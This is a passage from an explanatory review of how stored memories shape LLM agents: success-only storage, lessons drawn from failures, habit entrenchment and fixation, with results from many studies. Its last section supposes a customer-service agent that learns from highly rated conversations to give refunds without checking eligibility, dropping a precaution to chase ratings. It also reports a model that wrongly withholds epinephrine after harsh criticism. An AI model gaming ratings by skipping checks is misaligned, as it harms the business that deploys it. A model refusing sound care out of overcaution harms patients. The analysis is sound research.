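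To isolate the effect of discarding guidance, Wang and colleagues compared Anti-Persistence with a version that stored its guidance for later tasks. On ALFWorld, Llama-4-Scout solved 26.7% of tasks when the guidance was stored and 54.7% when it was discarded. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, the figures were 92.7% and 96.0%. On WebShop, discarding the guidance raised Llama-4-Scout's result from 34.0% to 46.3% and Qwen3-Coder-Next's from 47.3% to 54.0%.

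This is the best evidence that storing the guidance does harm, but it doesn't show how. Stored guidance may mislead the agent directly, leave less room in the context for episodes, or shape later episodes and so reproduce its errors. Only the last is error reproduction. The 12-point fall with the fixed collection of skills shows that stored lessons can do comparable damage without reproducing errors.

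Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Memory*, tested a very similar design and found two other reasons why it might work. Their agent stores raw episodes that a model judges successful, and another model uses them to write temporary guidance for each task. When they stored lessons instead, success fell by 1.7 to 2.9 points on ALFWorld and by 6.8 to 8.2 on WebShop. When the model that wrote the guidance couldn't see the current task, success fell by up to 3.1 points on ALFWorld and 4.6 on WebShop. These results come from versions without extra training. Waiting to write guidance until the task is known thus preserves details and lets the model select the relevant ones, and both would help even if every stored lesson were correct.

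In their tests, temporary guidance also beat stored lessons when Gemini 2.5 Pro was both agent and writer. It reached 61.0% on WebShop, compared with 41.0% for the best stored lessons from the same writer. With a weak writer, Qwen3-8B, in both roles and no training, temporary guidance scored 11.7% on WebShop, below the 13.6% for the best stored lessons.

### Worse than episodes, usually better than nothing

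The title of Wang and colleagues' paper, *More Memory, Worse Agents*, overstates its results. Their lesson memory beat the memory-free ReAct agent in all nine settings, by 8.3 points on average, though some margins were small, such as two points for Gemma on WebShop. Lessons usually did worse than raw episodes, as in other tests, and adding lessons to episodes often lowered the score. But the results don't show that agents with stored lessons generally do worse than agents with no memory.

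The largest exception is ExpeL with Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld, where the score fell from 29.3% without memory to 7.2%. The same method raised Qwen3-Coder-Next from 70.4% to 88.0% on the same benchmark, so neither the method nor the tasks alone can explain the fall. ExpeL also scored below ReAct by 4.4 points with Llama on ScienceWorld and by 4.7 with Gemma on WebShop. The only other methods that scored below ReAct were the combined memory (by 2.2 points with Llama) and AutoRefine (by 0.9 with Gemma), both on ScienceWorld.

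Llama with the combined memory comes closest to the pattern in the title, because its performance declined in later rounds, particularly on ScienceWorld, where it ended up making only 1.15 model calls per task, compared with 5.25 with the episode memory. It may have been giving up almost immediately, although with the lesson memory it made 1.33 calls per task and still solved 18.9% of the tasks.

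Zhou and colleagues found similar results. Agents mostly scored higher with stored lessons than without memory, but with GPT-5.4 on WebShop, three of the five versions they tested scored below the agent's 32.6% without memory. The lowest scored 26.9%, even though GPT-5.4 had written the lessons itself.

Some stored lessons also stay useful. In *Self-Direction*, the method in *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026), an agent repairs a mistake and keeps the lesson. Of the repairs that worked once, 76.9% still worked when the agent met the task a second time and 67.3% the third time, compared with 52.4% and 42.9% for an agent that simply retried. The agent was repeating the same tasks, where a lesson is most likely to apply.

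## What a memory of successes alone leaves out

Anti-Persistence keeps failed episodes so that a model can turn them into warnings, but many other designs discard them. Success-only storage keeps only episodes that a judge has accepted as successful, or lessons drawn from them. This protects the memory from many errors, as the strict filter did in Xiong and colleagues' experiments, but the agent can't tell from its memory how often a strategy fails or what it has already tried without success.

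### How Agent Workflow Memory learns from successes

Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Workflow Memory*, described a success-only design that many later studies use as a comparison. They built it for agents that operate websites. The agent starts with descriptions of basic actions such as clicking and typing, then works through a stream of tasks:

1. The agent attempts a task, such as ordering dry cat food on Amazon.
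2. A language model reads the episode and labels it 1 for success or 0 for failure, without an answer key.
3. If the label is 0, nothing from the episode enters the memory.
4. If the label is 1, a model extracts workflows, which are routines that many tasks share, such as searching for a product. It replaces "dry cat food" with a placeholder for any product name. Each workflow has a short description and a series of steps, and each step gives the state of the page, the reasoning and the action.
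5. The new workflows join the old ones in memory, and the agent reads them when it attempts the next task.

Workflows can build on one another. On a map website, the agent first learned to find a place by its name, then used those steps in a longer workflow for finding the place's zip code.

With this method, a GPT-4 agent completed 35.5% of the 812 tasks in WebArena, a benchmark that covers five websites. The best earlier agent that didn't rely on human-written workflows completed 23.5%. The new agent also needed about two fewer steps per task than a version of that earlier agent that read web pages in the same format.

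Storing only successes makes sense for this kind of memory. A workflow is a series of actions that reaches a goal, and a successful episode contains at least one. A failed episode contains no complete workflow, so a model would have to work out what went wrong before it could write anything useful. The paper nevertheless criticises earlier agents for learning from neither their successes nor their failures, and its own method learns only from successes. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the method can't draw lessons from recoveries or inefficient attempts.

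### The missing denominator

Suppose an agent has tried two strategies for the same kind of task. Strategy A succeeded in 6 of 20 attempts (30%), and strategy B succeeded in 4 of 5 (80%). A memory that stores only successes then holds 6 records of A and 4 of B, so the worse strategy looks better supported.

In general, if the agent has tried strategy *i* a total of *nᵢ* times with success rate *pᵢ*, then

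share of records that show strategy *i* = *nᵢpᵢ* / Σⱼ *nⱼpⱼ*

The denominator sums over all strategies. Here A's share is 6/(6 + 4), or 60%. A has more successes in memory than B whenever the agent has tried A more than 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, times as often. The count therefore depends on both how well a strategy works and how often the agent used it.

Keeping the 15 discarded failures would let the agent distinguish strategy A, with 6 successes in 20 tries, from strategy B, with 4 in 5. It would also show how little the agent knows about B, since a strategy that works half the time has about a 19% chance of succeeding at least four times in five tries.

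An unreliable judge makes the distortion worse. If it accepts 90% of successes and 30% of failures, as in the earlier illustration, the store will hold on average 9.6 records of A and 3.9 of B. This raises A's share to 71%, because A has more failures for the judge to mistake for successes.

Merging duplicate records doesn't help, because each strategy would then appear once and the agent would have no reason to prefer B. If the duplicates stay, an agent that favours the strategy with more records will add to that strategy's lead.

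### Dead ends, unsolved tasks and bad steps

A success-only memory also contains no warnings about dead ends. If an agent fails a task because it keeps looking for an old order with a search box that finds only products, it discards the episode and may repeat the mistake.

*AMBER* (2026) measured a similar effect within single tasks. Its web agent appends to its notes, whereas the baseline, MemAgent, overwrites them. After an action was rejected as invalid, MemAgent's notes always mentioned the error one step later, but only 26% of the time after two steps and under 1% after five. MemAgent repeated a rejected action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 for AMBER. Append-only notes also preserve other information, so the lost error messages may not explain the whole difference.

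A memory of successes alone also holds nothing about the kinds of task the agent has never solved, which are where it most needs help. Records of failed attempts may help with these tasks. *HALO* (2026) describes an agent that designs nanophotonic devices, which control light with very small structures. In its first runs, the agent needed more than one round of feedback to solve each of 16 design tasks. When it could read the three most relevant failed episodes from earlier runs, it solved 10 of the 16 in the first round. Some of this improvement might have come from simply rerunning the tasks, because they were chosen for their slow first runs. The experiment also reused failures from an existing pool and did not test transfer to new tasks.

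Successful episodes can contain bad steps too, like the needless search of the kitchen cabinets. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) compared the effect of stored memories on individual episodes with the final result. Of 16 episodes in which a memory did harm, 5 still passed. In one of them, a stored skill sent the agent to the wrong component, but the agent recovered and solved the task. Of 383 episodes in which a memory helped, 89 failed. A filter that considers only the outcome would keep the 5 episodes in which a memory did harm and discard the 89 in which one helped.

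Even when a successful attempt contains no obvious mistake, it doesn't show which action caused the success. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026), a robot had to put a pen in a holder. In four of its seven training successes, the success signal came while the robot was adjusting a pen that already seemed to be standing in the holder. The resulting lesson was to make these adjustments, with a caveat that they might not be the cause, and the robot succeeded in only 5 of 20 tests. When the same system had to tighten a nut, it followed stored coordinates closely in both its 14 successes and its 6 failures. A memory of only the successes wouldn't show that following those coordinates sometimes fails.

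### What happens when the memory includes failures

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025; final version at ICLR 2026) directly tested the effect of adding failures. As in Agent Workflow Memory, a model judges each attempt without an answer key, but ReasoningBank learns from failures as well as successes. A model extracts strategies that worked from the successes, and pitfalls and ways to avoid them from the failures. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and a longer explanation. New lessons join the store without changing the old ones, and the agent searches the store for lessons from similar past tasks.

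The comparison tested an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash on WebArena's 187 shopping tasks. It included Agent Workflow Memory and Synapse, which stores past episodes as examples. Without memory, the agent completed 39.0% of the tasks.

| Memory method | Successes only | Successes and failures |
|---|---|---|
| Synapse | 40.6% | 41.7% |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 44.4% | 42.2% |
| ReasoningBank | 46.5% | 49.7% |

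Agent Workflow Memory got worse when it received failures, probably because it extracts reusable routines even from failed attempts. ReasoningBank improved, which suggests that failures need different treatment from successes. But with failures added, Synapse solved only 2 more tasks, Agent Workflow Memory 4 fewer and ReasoningBank 6 more, on one group of tasks with one model. ReasoningBank gained 10.7 points over the agent without memory, and 7.5 of those came from successes alone.

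The judge was right only 72.7% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges of different accuracy by randomly flipping correct labels, and found similar results for accuracies between 70% and 90%. But random flips are a milder test than a real judge's repeated mistakes.

*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) varied the same factor on ScienceWorld and on PlanCraft, a set of crafting problems from Minecraft. A model wrote lessons from successful runs, failed runs or both, and the agent used them on new tasks. The agent scored higher with lessons from failures alone than with lessons from successes alone, and highest with lessons from both.

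Lessons from failures also carried the greatest risk. Lee and colleagues measured regression, the share of tasks that the agent usually solves without memory but fails with it. With failure lessons alone, regression reached 9.3% on PlanCraft and 9.4% on ScienceWorld, the highest of the three conditions. Some of this must be ordinary variation, since rerunning the agent without memory gave 9.7% regression across all eight test sets.

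### Failures and successes can help in different ways

A single success rate may not show what each kind of lesson contributes. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on requests with several parts, each needing a different tool. The agent had to search for the tools, choose among them and call them with the right inputs. The study compared four memory settings on 720 tasks each.

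| Lessons in memory | Needed tools found | Relevant calls that were correct | Turns per task | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2% | 50.5% | 6.1 | 68.1% |
| From failures | 81.0% | 49.0% | 6.3 | 71.0% |
| From successes | 78.7% | 56.2% | 5.4 | 72.2% |
| From both | 81.1% | 53.7% | 5.5 | 73.2% |

Failure lessons helped the agent find more of the tools it needed, while success lessons helped it work faster and make fewer bad calls. One request required ten pieces of evidence. Without memory, the agent made one general search and selected 20% of the necessary tools. With either kind of lesson, it selected 80%, but took ten turns with failure lessons and five with success lessons.

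All three kinds of memory gave significantly more correct answers than no memory, but they did not differ significantly from one another. The memory with both kinds of lesson could hold up to 20 lessons instead of 10, so its small lead may come from the extra space. The study also doesn't quite test success-only storage, because a model drew both kinds of lesson from individual steps, so a failed episode could contribute a success lesson.

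The format of the memory also matters. In *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested agents with memories stored as either condensed episodes or one-sentence principles. Half of the 400 test questions have no answer, for example because they rest on a false premise. The score gives 70% of the weight to correct answers and 30% to appropriate responses to the unanswerable questions.

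| Backbone and format | No memory | Successes | Failures | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, condensed episodes | 41.6 | 47.8 | 43.8 | 46.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, principles | 41.6 | 43.5 | 46.9 | 45.9 |
| Qwen3-235B, condensed episodes | 42.0 | 48.4 | 39.5 | 40.9 |

Condensed episodes worked best with both models when they came only from successes, and with Qwen3-235B, adding failures removed all the benefit of memory. Principles drawn from failures worked better than principles drawn from successes, although with Qwen3-235B neither kind alone beat the agent without memory. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the best single format was a workflow written only from successes, which scored 53.4.

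Few experiments isolate the effect of storing failures in this way. ReasoningBank scored 68.5% and Agent Workflow Memory 54.5% on EvoMemBench, a benchmark for memory methods, but they averaged 81.7% and 81.6%, respectively, in Lee and colleagues' main comparison. The two methods also differ in how they write and retrieve lessons, so neither comparison shows how much the stored failures contributed.

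Small test sets are another obstacle. *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026) had agents retry real Python bugs with or without a memory of the failed attempt, and couldn't establish whether the memory raised the success rate. Only 52 tasks contributed failures, and reliably detecting a 7-point gain would have taken 106 to 210. The gain from failures in ReasoningBank was less than half that size. In a control condition, the agent learned only that its previous attempt had failed. This notice alone had no significant effect, so any benefit would have to come from the details of the failure.

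### The case for storing only successes

An agent that keeps its failures may imitate them, as Xiong and colleagues' agents did when they stored every attempt. *RRM* (2026), which describes a memory for agents that search through text and images, warns that complete failed episodes may lead an agent to repeat its errors. The memory therefore stores only corrective advice about the search.

To write such advice, the model has to diagnose the failure, often with little evidence. A success label shows that the whole series of actions reached the goal, but a failure label shows only that something was wrong or missing. In a 20-step attempt, the problem could be any one of the steps or a step the agent never took. *Auto-Dreamer* (2026) prints a ReasoningBank-style prompt for extracting lessons from failures. The model is told that the attempt failed and asked to reflect on why before writing up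 to three lessons, so the cause it identifies is its own guess.

In one PlanCraft example, a lesson from a failed run ruled out a valid crafting procedure that another lesson recommended. The agent followed the first lesson and failed.

False warnings are also hard to correct. An agent may try a bad recipe, fail and learn that it is bad, but if it heeds a bad warning, it avoids the action and gets no evidence against the warning. Du gives the example of an agent that concludes a certain call to another program always returns errors and never makes that call again. Success-only storage avoids this particular trap because it contains no prohibitions.

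A memory of successes alone can still contain wrong lessons, because a model can misread a success too. Lee and colleagues had a model examine 355 cases in which an agent with memory failed a task it had always solved without memory. ExpeL, which learned only from successful runs in this study, accounted for 101 of these cases, and the model traced 31 of them to a wrong rule. One such rule was that an ALFWorld lamp task is finished once the object is next to the lit lamp, although the run behind the rule contradicted it. For Agent Workflow Memory, the model attributed only 2 of 68 cases to a wrong workflow. Recording the steps of a success may be safer than explaining why they worked, though these causes are a model's judgement.

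### What makes a failure usable

A failed episode needs at least a clear label so that the agent doesn't treat it as an example to follow. *RRM* goes further and stores lessons from failures separately from lessons from successes, with stricter conditions for their use, because a failure provides only a hypothesis about what went wrong.

Comparing a failed attempt with a successful one can narrow down the cause of the failure. If two attempts at the same task differ mainly in whether the agent picked up the tomato before heating it, that difference is a good candidate. Anti-Persistence includes a success with its failed episodes for this reason. *Memory as Belief* (2026) gives a model several labelled attempts at the same problem and tells it to trust the successful ones when they conflict with the failed ones. If every attempt failed, the model may write only a pitfall or a check, not a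 positive answer. This limit is sensible because failures can show that something doesn't work without showing what does.

Comparing successes with failures doesn't test the diagnosis of what went wrong, so some systems test a lesson before storing it. *Mistake Notebook Learning* (Tang et al., 2026) groups similar failures, writes one note for each group, and updates the memory only if performance on the batch improves.

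*From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (2026) tests the size and direction of a lesson's effect before adding it to memory. On ALFWorld, its agent succeeded in 61.2% of tasks without memory and 96.3% with tested lessons from both successes and failures. The success rate fell to 86.8% without the failure lessons and to 83.8% without the success lessons. It fell further, to 73.4%, when the system kept both kinds of lesson but dropped both tests, so testing the lessons mattered more here than including either kind.

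When such tests require too many resources, the agent can at least keep the evidence behind its lessons. In Lee and colleagues' WikiTrace, every lesson links to the run it came from, and the agent is instructed to open that run if the lesson came from a failure, conflicts with another lesson or lacks necessary details. In the PlanCraft example, the agent opened the successful run, saw that the procedure worked and ignored the false warning. When the memory held only lessons from failures, access to the runs reduced regression from 9.3% to 7.1% on PlanCraft, but only from 9.4% to 8.9% on ScienceWorld.

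Du suggests requiring a lesson about an unreliable program to cite three concrete failures. That would block a warning based on a single accident, but not one based on three failures during the same server outage. If the memory recorded when each failure happened, the agent could notice that they happened together and try the call again.

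## How early habits crowd out better strategies

An agent may keep using a strategy because it stored that strategy early and often, although a better one exists. Such a habit can form even when every record behind it is accurate, with no false lessons and no failures that a judge mistook for successes.

Suppose an agent answers questions about a customer's past orders on a shopping website. In its first task, it pages through the order history until it finds the right order, and it stores the episode as a success. In the next task, it retrieves that episode, pages through the history the same way, and stores another success. The website also has a date filter that would find orders more reliably. But the agent never uses the filter, so it never records a success with it, and its memory searches keep returning paging episodes.

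The loop depends on the agent imitating what it retrieves, as Xiong and colleagues' agents often did. A memory that stores only successes already favours whichever strategy the agent has tried most, and imitation makes the agent more likely to try that strategy again.

### A model with two strategies

This example uses invented numbers to show when the better strategy can catch up. Strategy A, paging, succeeds in 50% of tasks, and strategy B, the date filter, succeeds in 80%. The agent stores only successes, and its memory starts with 10 records of A and 1 of B. The table compares four ways of choosing a strategy.

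| How the agent chooses | Tasks in which it tries B at first | B's share of new records | What happens to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows one record picked at random | 9% | 14% | Catches up slowly |
| Follows the majority of three random records (store of 100 A and 10 B) | 2% | 3% | Falls further behind |
| Always follows the most common strategy | 0% | 0% | The agent never tries it |
| Follows the most common strategy, but picks A or B at random in 10% of tasks | 5% | 8% | Stays behind |

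In the first row, the agent chooses in proportion to the number of records. If *a* and *b* are the numbers of records of A and B, each task adds on average 0.5*a*/(*a*+*b*) records of A and 0.8*b*/(*a*+*b*) records of B. B starts with 9% of all records and receives 14% of the new ones, so its share rises. Since B's success rate is 1.6 times A's, the two numbers follow the curve

*b* = (*a*/10)^1.6

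After 100 tasks, the memory holds about 52 records of A and 14 of B. The counts become equal at about 464 each, after nearly 1,500 tasks. By then the agent has succeeded in 62% of its tasks, whereas it would have succeeded in 80% using only B. The curve shows average growth, and individual runs would vary widely because B's progress depends heavily on luck while it has few records.

The majority rule is more troubling because B's share can shrink even though B is better. In a large store, B's share grows only if it already exceeds about 29%. Below that, the agent picks B too rarely for its higher success rate to compensate.

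Real agents' retrieval methods roughly resemble these rules. An agent that reads only the most similar episode picks almost at random if similarity depends on details unrelated to the strategy, such as the customer's name. Many agents read several episodes at once, and a model that copies the pattern most of those episodes share behaves more like the majority rule. Ranking lessons by votes, as ExpeL does, moves an agent closer to always using the most common strategy. Deleting rarely retrieved records has the same effect, because B's only record would be among the first deleted.

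The illustration is also simplified in assuming that the agent can learn about B only from memory. An agent with a capable backbone might find the date filter on the page or have learned in training that such filters exist, which would weaken the habit.

### How exploration and forgetting change the result

Exploration means the agent sometimes tries a strategy it wouldn't normally choose. The last row of the table shows that occasional exploration isn't enough if the agent keeps counting stored successes. B gains records faster than A only if the agent tries B in more than 38% of tasks, which is far more exploration than most designers would accept.

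A little exploration helps much more if the memory also records failures. After 100 tasks, the memory would show about four successes in five tries of B and about 48 in 95 tries of A, which is a good reason to try B more often.

An agent that records failures still needs to explore. B has a one-in-five chance of failing on its first try. If it does, and the agent then always chooses the strategy with the higher recorded success rate, the agent will never try B again, because B's recorded rate is zero. The exploration bonus in Anti-Persistence guards against this kind of mistake, though there the agent chooses among ways of using memory rather than strategies for the task.

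Forgetting can help or harm B. Suppose the memory has room for only 11 records, each new success replaces a randomly chosen old record, and the agent again follows one record picked at random. Sooner or later, one strategy fills the whole store. The chance that B takes over is

(1 − 1/1.6) / (1 − 1/1.6¹¹) ≈ 38%

In the other 62% of cases, the better strategy, B, disappears from memory. If the agent always uses the most common strategy, random forgetting will eventually remove B's only record.

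A better rule would limit how many records each strategy can have. With one record each, an agent that picks at random would try B half the time and succeed in 65% of tasks. But the designer would need a way to recognise that two differently worded records describe the same strategy.

### A workflow that kept agents turning pages

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of a single stored workflow by removing it from an agent's memory. GPT-5.4-mini had written eight workflows for WebShop from 128 expert episodes, all of which ended in a perfect purchase. The eighth, the paging workflow that lacks a stopping condition, covers cases where the first page of results has no good match. Its steps are to click "Next", open a product, select the required options and buy. It also doesn't describe how to recognise a suitable product, and no other workflow includes turning a page.

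Two agents then tried the same 50 shopping tasks with all eight workflows and with the first seven.

| In 50 tasks | GPT-5.4-mini, eight workflows | GPT-5.4-mini, seven workflows | GPT-5-mini, eight workflows | GPT-5-mini, seven workflows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect purchases | 7 | 14 | 18 | 23 |
| Tasks with any purchase | 14 | 21 | 28 | 33 |
| Page turns | 421 | 181 | 559 | 246 |
| Searches | 81 | 142 | 117 | 183 |
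| Product pages opened | 42 | 72 | 70 | 97 |

Each condition ran only once, so some of the additional purchases may be due to chance. The change in behaviour is more convincing. Without the workflow, both agents turned fewer than half as many pages, searched more often and opened more products. But page turning was still their most frequent action, so the workflow wasn't its only cause.

GPT-5.4-mini left the page-turning workflow unchanged when it went through the same 128 episodes twice more, although it doubled the number of workflows to 16. Most of the new workflows repeated existing advice for particular kinds of product. The episodes came from experts, not from agents that had used the page-turning workflow, so they gave no evidence that it needed correcting.

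For the same reason, the experiment shows only part of the loop. The stored routine influenced what the agents did and crowded out more useful actions. But the agents' behaviour added nothing to memory, so the routine didn't persist by accumulating records.

The ALFWorld memory that filled up with advice about the desk lamp also lost a reliable strategy for fetching two objects. After 20 updates, it included advice to fetch them one at a time. After 200 updates, that advice was gone, and 15 entries recommended carrying both objects in one trip, with no instructions for when that was impossible. Zhang and colleagues describe the repeated entries as crowding out more varied advice, and they partly blame the memory's limit of 50 entries. But the memory held only 38 entries at the end, so a lack of space may not be the reason. A model rewrote the whole memory at every update and may have failed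 to preserve the advice. Here too, the episodes came from a prepared collection, not from agents following the stored advice.

Early lessons can also influence which lessons a model writes later. When a model could only append lessons, hiding the existing ones from it raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on ARC-AGI Stream from 50% to 70%.

### When accurate memories cause fixation

The page-turning workflow was badly written, but a strategy can also mislead an agent even when every stored example is correct. *MemTrapBench* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,050 scripted problems in four groups. In each problem, a conversation of 18 to 40 turns establishes a method, rule, criticism or belief, and the final question calls for something different. The same model also answers the final question without the conversation.

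In some of the problems, the model must combine four given numbers to reach 24. The stored examples contain correct solutions that use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The new numbers are 0, 2, 2 and 8, which require a factorial. Without memory, the model finds 8 × ((2 + 2) − 0!) = 24. With memory, it uses only basic arithmetic and outputs 8 × (2 + 2) − 0 = 24, although the left side equals 32.

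Gemini-3-Flash-Preview and Qwen3-30B both scored highest without memory on problems where a previously successful method no longer works. Gemini scored 71.0% without memory, 44.4% with the full conversation, and between 46.7% and 65.5% with four memory systems that compress or search the conversation. Qwen's corresponding scores were 63.2%, 50.9%, and between 47.2% and 56.6%. The scores average a judge model's ratings for correctness, format, relevance and efficiency, so they don't show exactly how often a model chose the wrong method.

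To test whether the decline came simply from having to read a long conversation, Wang, Luo and colleagues removed the misleading part of some conversations and kept the rest. In one group of problems, the user first asks for a strict XML format and later wants only one number from a local check. On a subset of this group, Gemini scored 92.3% without memory, 94.4% with the harmless conversation and 31.1% with the misleading one.

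This is strong evidence that the content causes the failures. But the reported comparison covers only the problems about a change of task and those about harsh criticism. It leaves out the group in which a previously successful method stops working, which is the closest to an entrenched habit.

On the same subset, a quarter of the conversation reduced the score to 36.0%, and more of it lowered the score only slightly further. If this also holds for an agent's own episodes, the first few records of a strategy may matter much more than the next hundred. The two-strategy model, however, treats every record equally.

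Harsh criticism can have the opposite effect and make a model avoid a good strategy. In one conversation, the model correctly recommends epinephrine for a child with a severe allergic reaction, and the user angrily replies that this child has a rare condition that makes the drug fatal. The model then declines to recommend epinephrine for a different, previously healthy child. When the conversation contains the same medical facts without the abuse, the model gives the right recommendation. In the illustration, the agent that abandons B after one failure makes a similar mistake.

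Wang, Luo and colleagues propose instructing the model to check whether the remembered material fits the current task. On 200 sampled problems, this instruction raised Gemini's scores by 11.3 to 14.9 points, depending on the memory system, and Qwen's by 2.5 to 4.2 points. It did not lower scores on an ordinary test of long-term memory. The instruction works best when the model can find the right method by itself, as Gemini could with the factorial. It gives the agent no evidence about strategies it has never tried.

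*MemTrapBench* is a stress test whose problems are designed to make the remembered method fail. It shows how accurate memories can mislead a model, but doesn't measure how often they do so in ordinary use. The model also doesn't choose its experiences, so the test can't show one strategy gaining records at another's expense. *The Compliance Trap* (2026) describes a different benchmark, also called MemTrapBench, in which agents working in a web browser adopted misleading memories 25 to 41 percentage points more often than helpful ones. The paper's explanation is that helpful memories often recommended what the model would have done anyway.

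### Longer histories and cooperation

In a repeated game, the players' own choices create the history they later read. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play the Prisoner's Dilemma and three related games for up to 500 rounds. Players in these games do better together if they cooperate, but each has a short-term reason not to. The players could see between 0 and 80 previous rounds. Seven models played each of the four games three times at every history length.

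Cooperation declined with longer histories in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, and remained high in the other ten. In the Trust Game, Gemma-3-12B cooperated 51.2% of the time with two rounds of history and 9.5% with 80, and its total reward fell by about 40%. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rate fell from 92.1% to 20.6%. A short history usually increased cooperation, since most models cooperated little without one.

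Liu and colleagues explain the decline as a loop. A player defects, another retaliates, and both actions remain visible for many rounds. Defections accumulate in the record, which makes further defection more likely. If this is right, small accidents early in a game should make similar runs end very differently.

Some results fit this prediction. In the Public Goods Game, Llama-4-Scout averaged 82.6% cooperation with two visible rounds and 45.8% with 80, while the standard deviation between runs rose from 0.2 to 24.0 points. But GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation fell from 43.5% to 5.2%, with a standard deviation of less than one point at both lengths. Because its runs had nearly the same cooperation rate at each length, chance differences in early rounds can't have mattered much. The model may cooperate less when it can see more history.

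Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of the history matters by changing it while keeping its length the same. The players still saw 80 rounds of the Trust Game, but only the latest two were real, and the other 78 were invented rounds in which everyone cooperated. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models, and the recovery was smaller when more of the real history remained visible.

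This is better evidence of a self-reinforcing habit than the page-turning experiment, because changing the record changed the players' later choices. But replacing nearly the whole history doesn't show that the first few rounds were decisive. Testing that would require changing only those rounds and letting the players continue from there.

A game with other players also differs from the choice between paging and filtering because an agent can try the date filter without relying on anyone else, whereas a player who cooperates alone may lose points to the others. Refusing to cooperate may be a reasonable response to the other player, even though both would do better by cooperating. The history also covers only one repeated game, so it is not a memory that the agent carries between separate tasks.

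Liu and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits. With 80 visible rounds, this raised its cooperation by 14.7 to 79.3 points, depending on the game. In the Traveler's Dilemma, however, runs with identical settings diverged at three of the history lengths. Most reached high cooperation, but 12% to 25% collapsed into defection. This split is probably the clearest sign in the paper that chance can determine which habit the players adopt.

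Access to earlier rounds can also help. *mini-psych-agent* (2026) compared several forms of memory with no memory on a set of psychological tasks. Memory improved performance in 149 of 204 comparisons, reduced it in 45 and made no difference in 10.

### Does the order of experience matter?

If early habits are hard to change, two agents given the same experiences in different orders should end up behaving differently, and the earliest experiences should have the most influence. *PATH-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how order affected eight agents with the same backbone but different forms of memory.

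The researchers first measured whether reading one solved task raised or lowered a model's score on another. They used these measurements to choose, for each test task, one group of tasks that should help and another that should interfere. An agent then attempted the test task, worked through five tasks from one group, attempted the test task again, worked through five more and attempted it a third time. They ran 30 sequences of programming tasks, five times each.

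The most recent experience had the greatest influence. When interfering tasks came first and helpful ones second, seven of the eight agents improved between the second and third attempts. In the reverse order, five of the eight lost some of what they had gained. In longer sequences of 100 tasks, the scores of five agents also drifted below the level they had reached after a short helpful warm-up, even when 70% of the tasks were helpful.

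These results count against the idea that an agent's first experiences determine its later behavior. But Yang, Zhang and colleagues measured the agents' scores, not which strategies they used. The agents also didn't store their attempts at the test task, so the experiment tests whether early experience has a lasting effect, but not whether a habit grows stronger as the agents repeat it on that task.

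One proposed remedy is to have a model judge each retrieved item before the agent reads it. The model keeps the item as it is, reduces it to general guidance or leaves it out. This reduced the loss of earlier gains for all three agents tested, on both programming and tool-use tasks. Like instructing the agent to check whether a memory fits, it can stop the agent from copying an unsuitable strategy, but it doesn't make the agent try a new one.

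Other evidence suggests that task order often has only a modest effect on average scores. In *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026), changing the task order produced a standard deviation of 1.8 on ALFWorld, compared with 1.1 from the language model's randomness. *Speculate with Memory* (2026) used memory to predict what an agent would see next. On ALFWorld, its predictions were correct 38.0% of the time when similar tasks were grouped and 42.4% when tasks were shuffled, probably because, according to the paper, grouping makes the early memory less diverse. Using memory still beat using none in every tested order on all six benchmarks.

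A small difference in average scores between task orders doesn't rule out entrenched habits. Two orders could lead an agent to adopt different strategies that work about equally well, or one order could entrench a bad strategy for a rare kind of task. To detect either case, researchers would have to record which strategy the agent used.

*Large Language Newsvendor* (2025) comes closer because it measures decisions. A model repeatedly decided how much stock to order before it knew the demand. Some runs switched from a high profit margin to a low one, and others did the reverse. The initial conditions continued to influence how the model adjusted its orders after the switch. However, the runs varied the initial profit margin, not the strategy the model used first.

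*Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) varied the order in which two models received the same information within one conversation. Both succeeded less often when an ambiguous version of the task came before the clarification than when the clarification came first. The paper presents this as only an initial sign that early assumptions persist, because a preference for recent text could also influence the result.

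There is therefore little direct evidence that an agent's early habits crowd out better strategies. Several experiments show that stored material can mislead a model, and the repeated games show that changing the record can change later behaviour. But none of these experiments started an agent with one of two workable strategies, let it add its own episodes to memory, and then counted how often it tried the other strategy.

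Such a test would need at least two groups of agents with the same backbone and the same tasks. One group would start with records of strategy A and the other with records of strategy B. If the first group still used A after many tasks and the second still used B, the starting records must have made the difference. A group without memory would show which strategy the backbone prefers, and a group that occasionally had to try the less common strategy would show whether exploration breaks the habit.

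*RoutePrism* (2026) builds a memory from the same material by two different routes and traces which records survive. It then restores a lost record and compares the effect with that of adding an irrelevant one. The benchmark covers questions about long conversations, but the same comparison could work for strategies. If an agent with 200 paging episodes in memory started using the date filter after researchers restored one filter episode, the missing record was probably why it had kept paging. If it continued to page, the number of paging episodes or the backbone's own bias toward paging would be a more likely cause.

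## How remembered successes can weaken safe behaviour

A habit can displace a precaution as easily as it displaces a better strategy. Suppose a customer-service agent stores every conversation that ends with a high rating. Checking whether a customer is entitled to a refund takes time and sometimes ends in a refusal, which customers rate poorly. Giving the refund without checking earns a high rating, and the stored conversation doesn't record the company's loss. The agent therefore accumulates examples of unchecked refunds and retrieves them when the next customer complains, even though nobody has attacked it or planted anything in its memory.

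Keeping only successful runs in memory favours this drift because a check's benefit is preventing harm, which rarely improves the score. A memory of completed tasks also contains few refusals, so an agent that consults it finds little guidance on when to stop.

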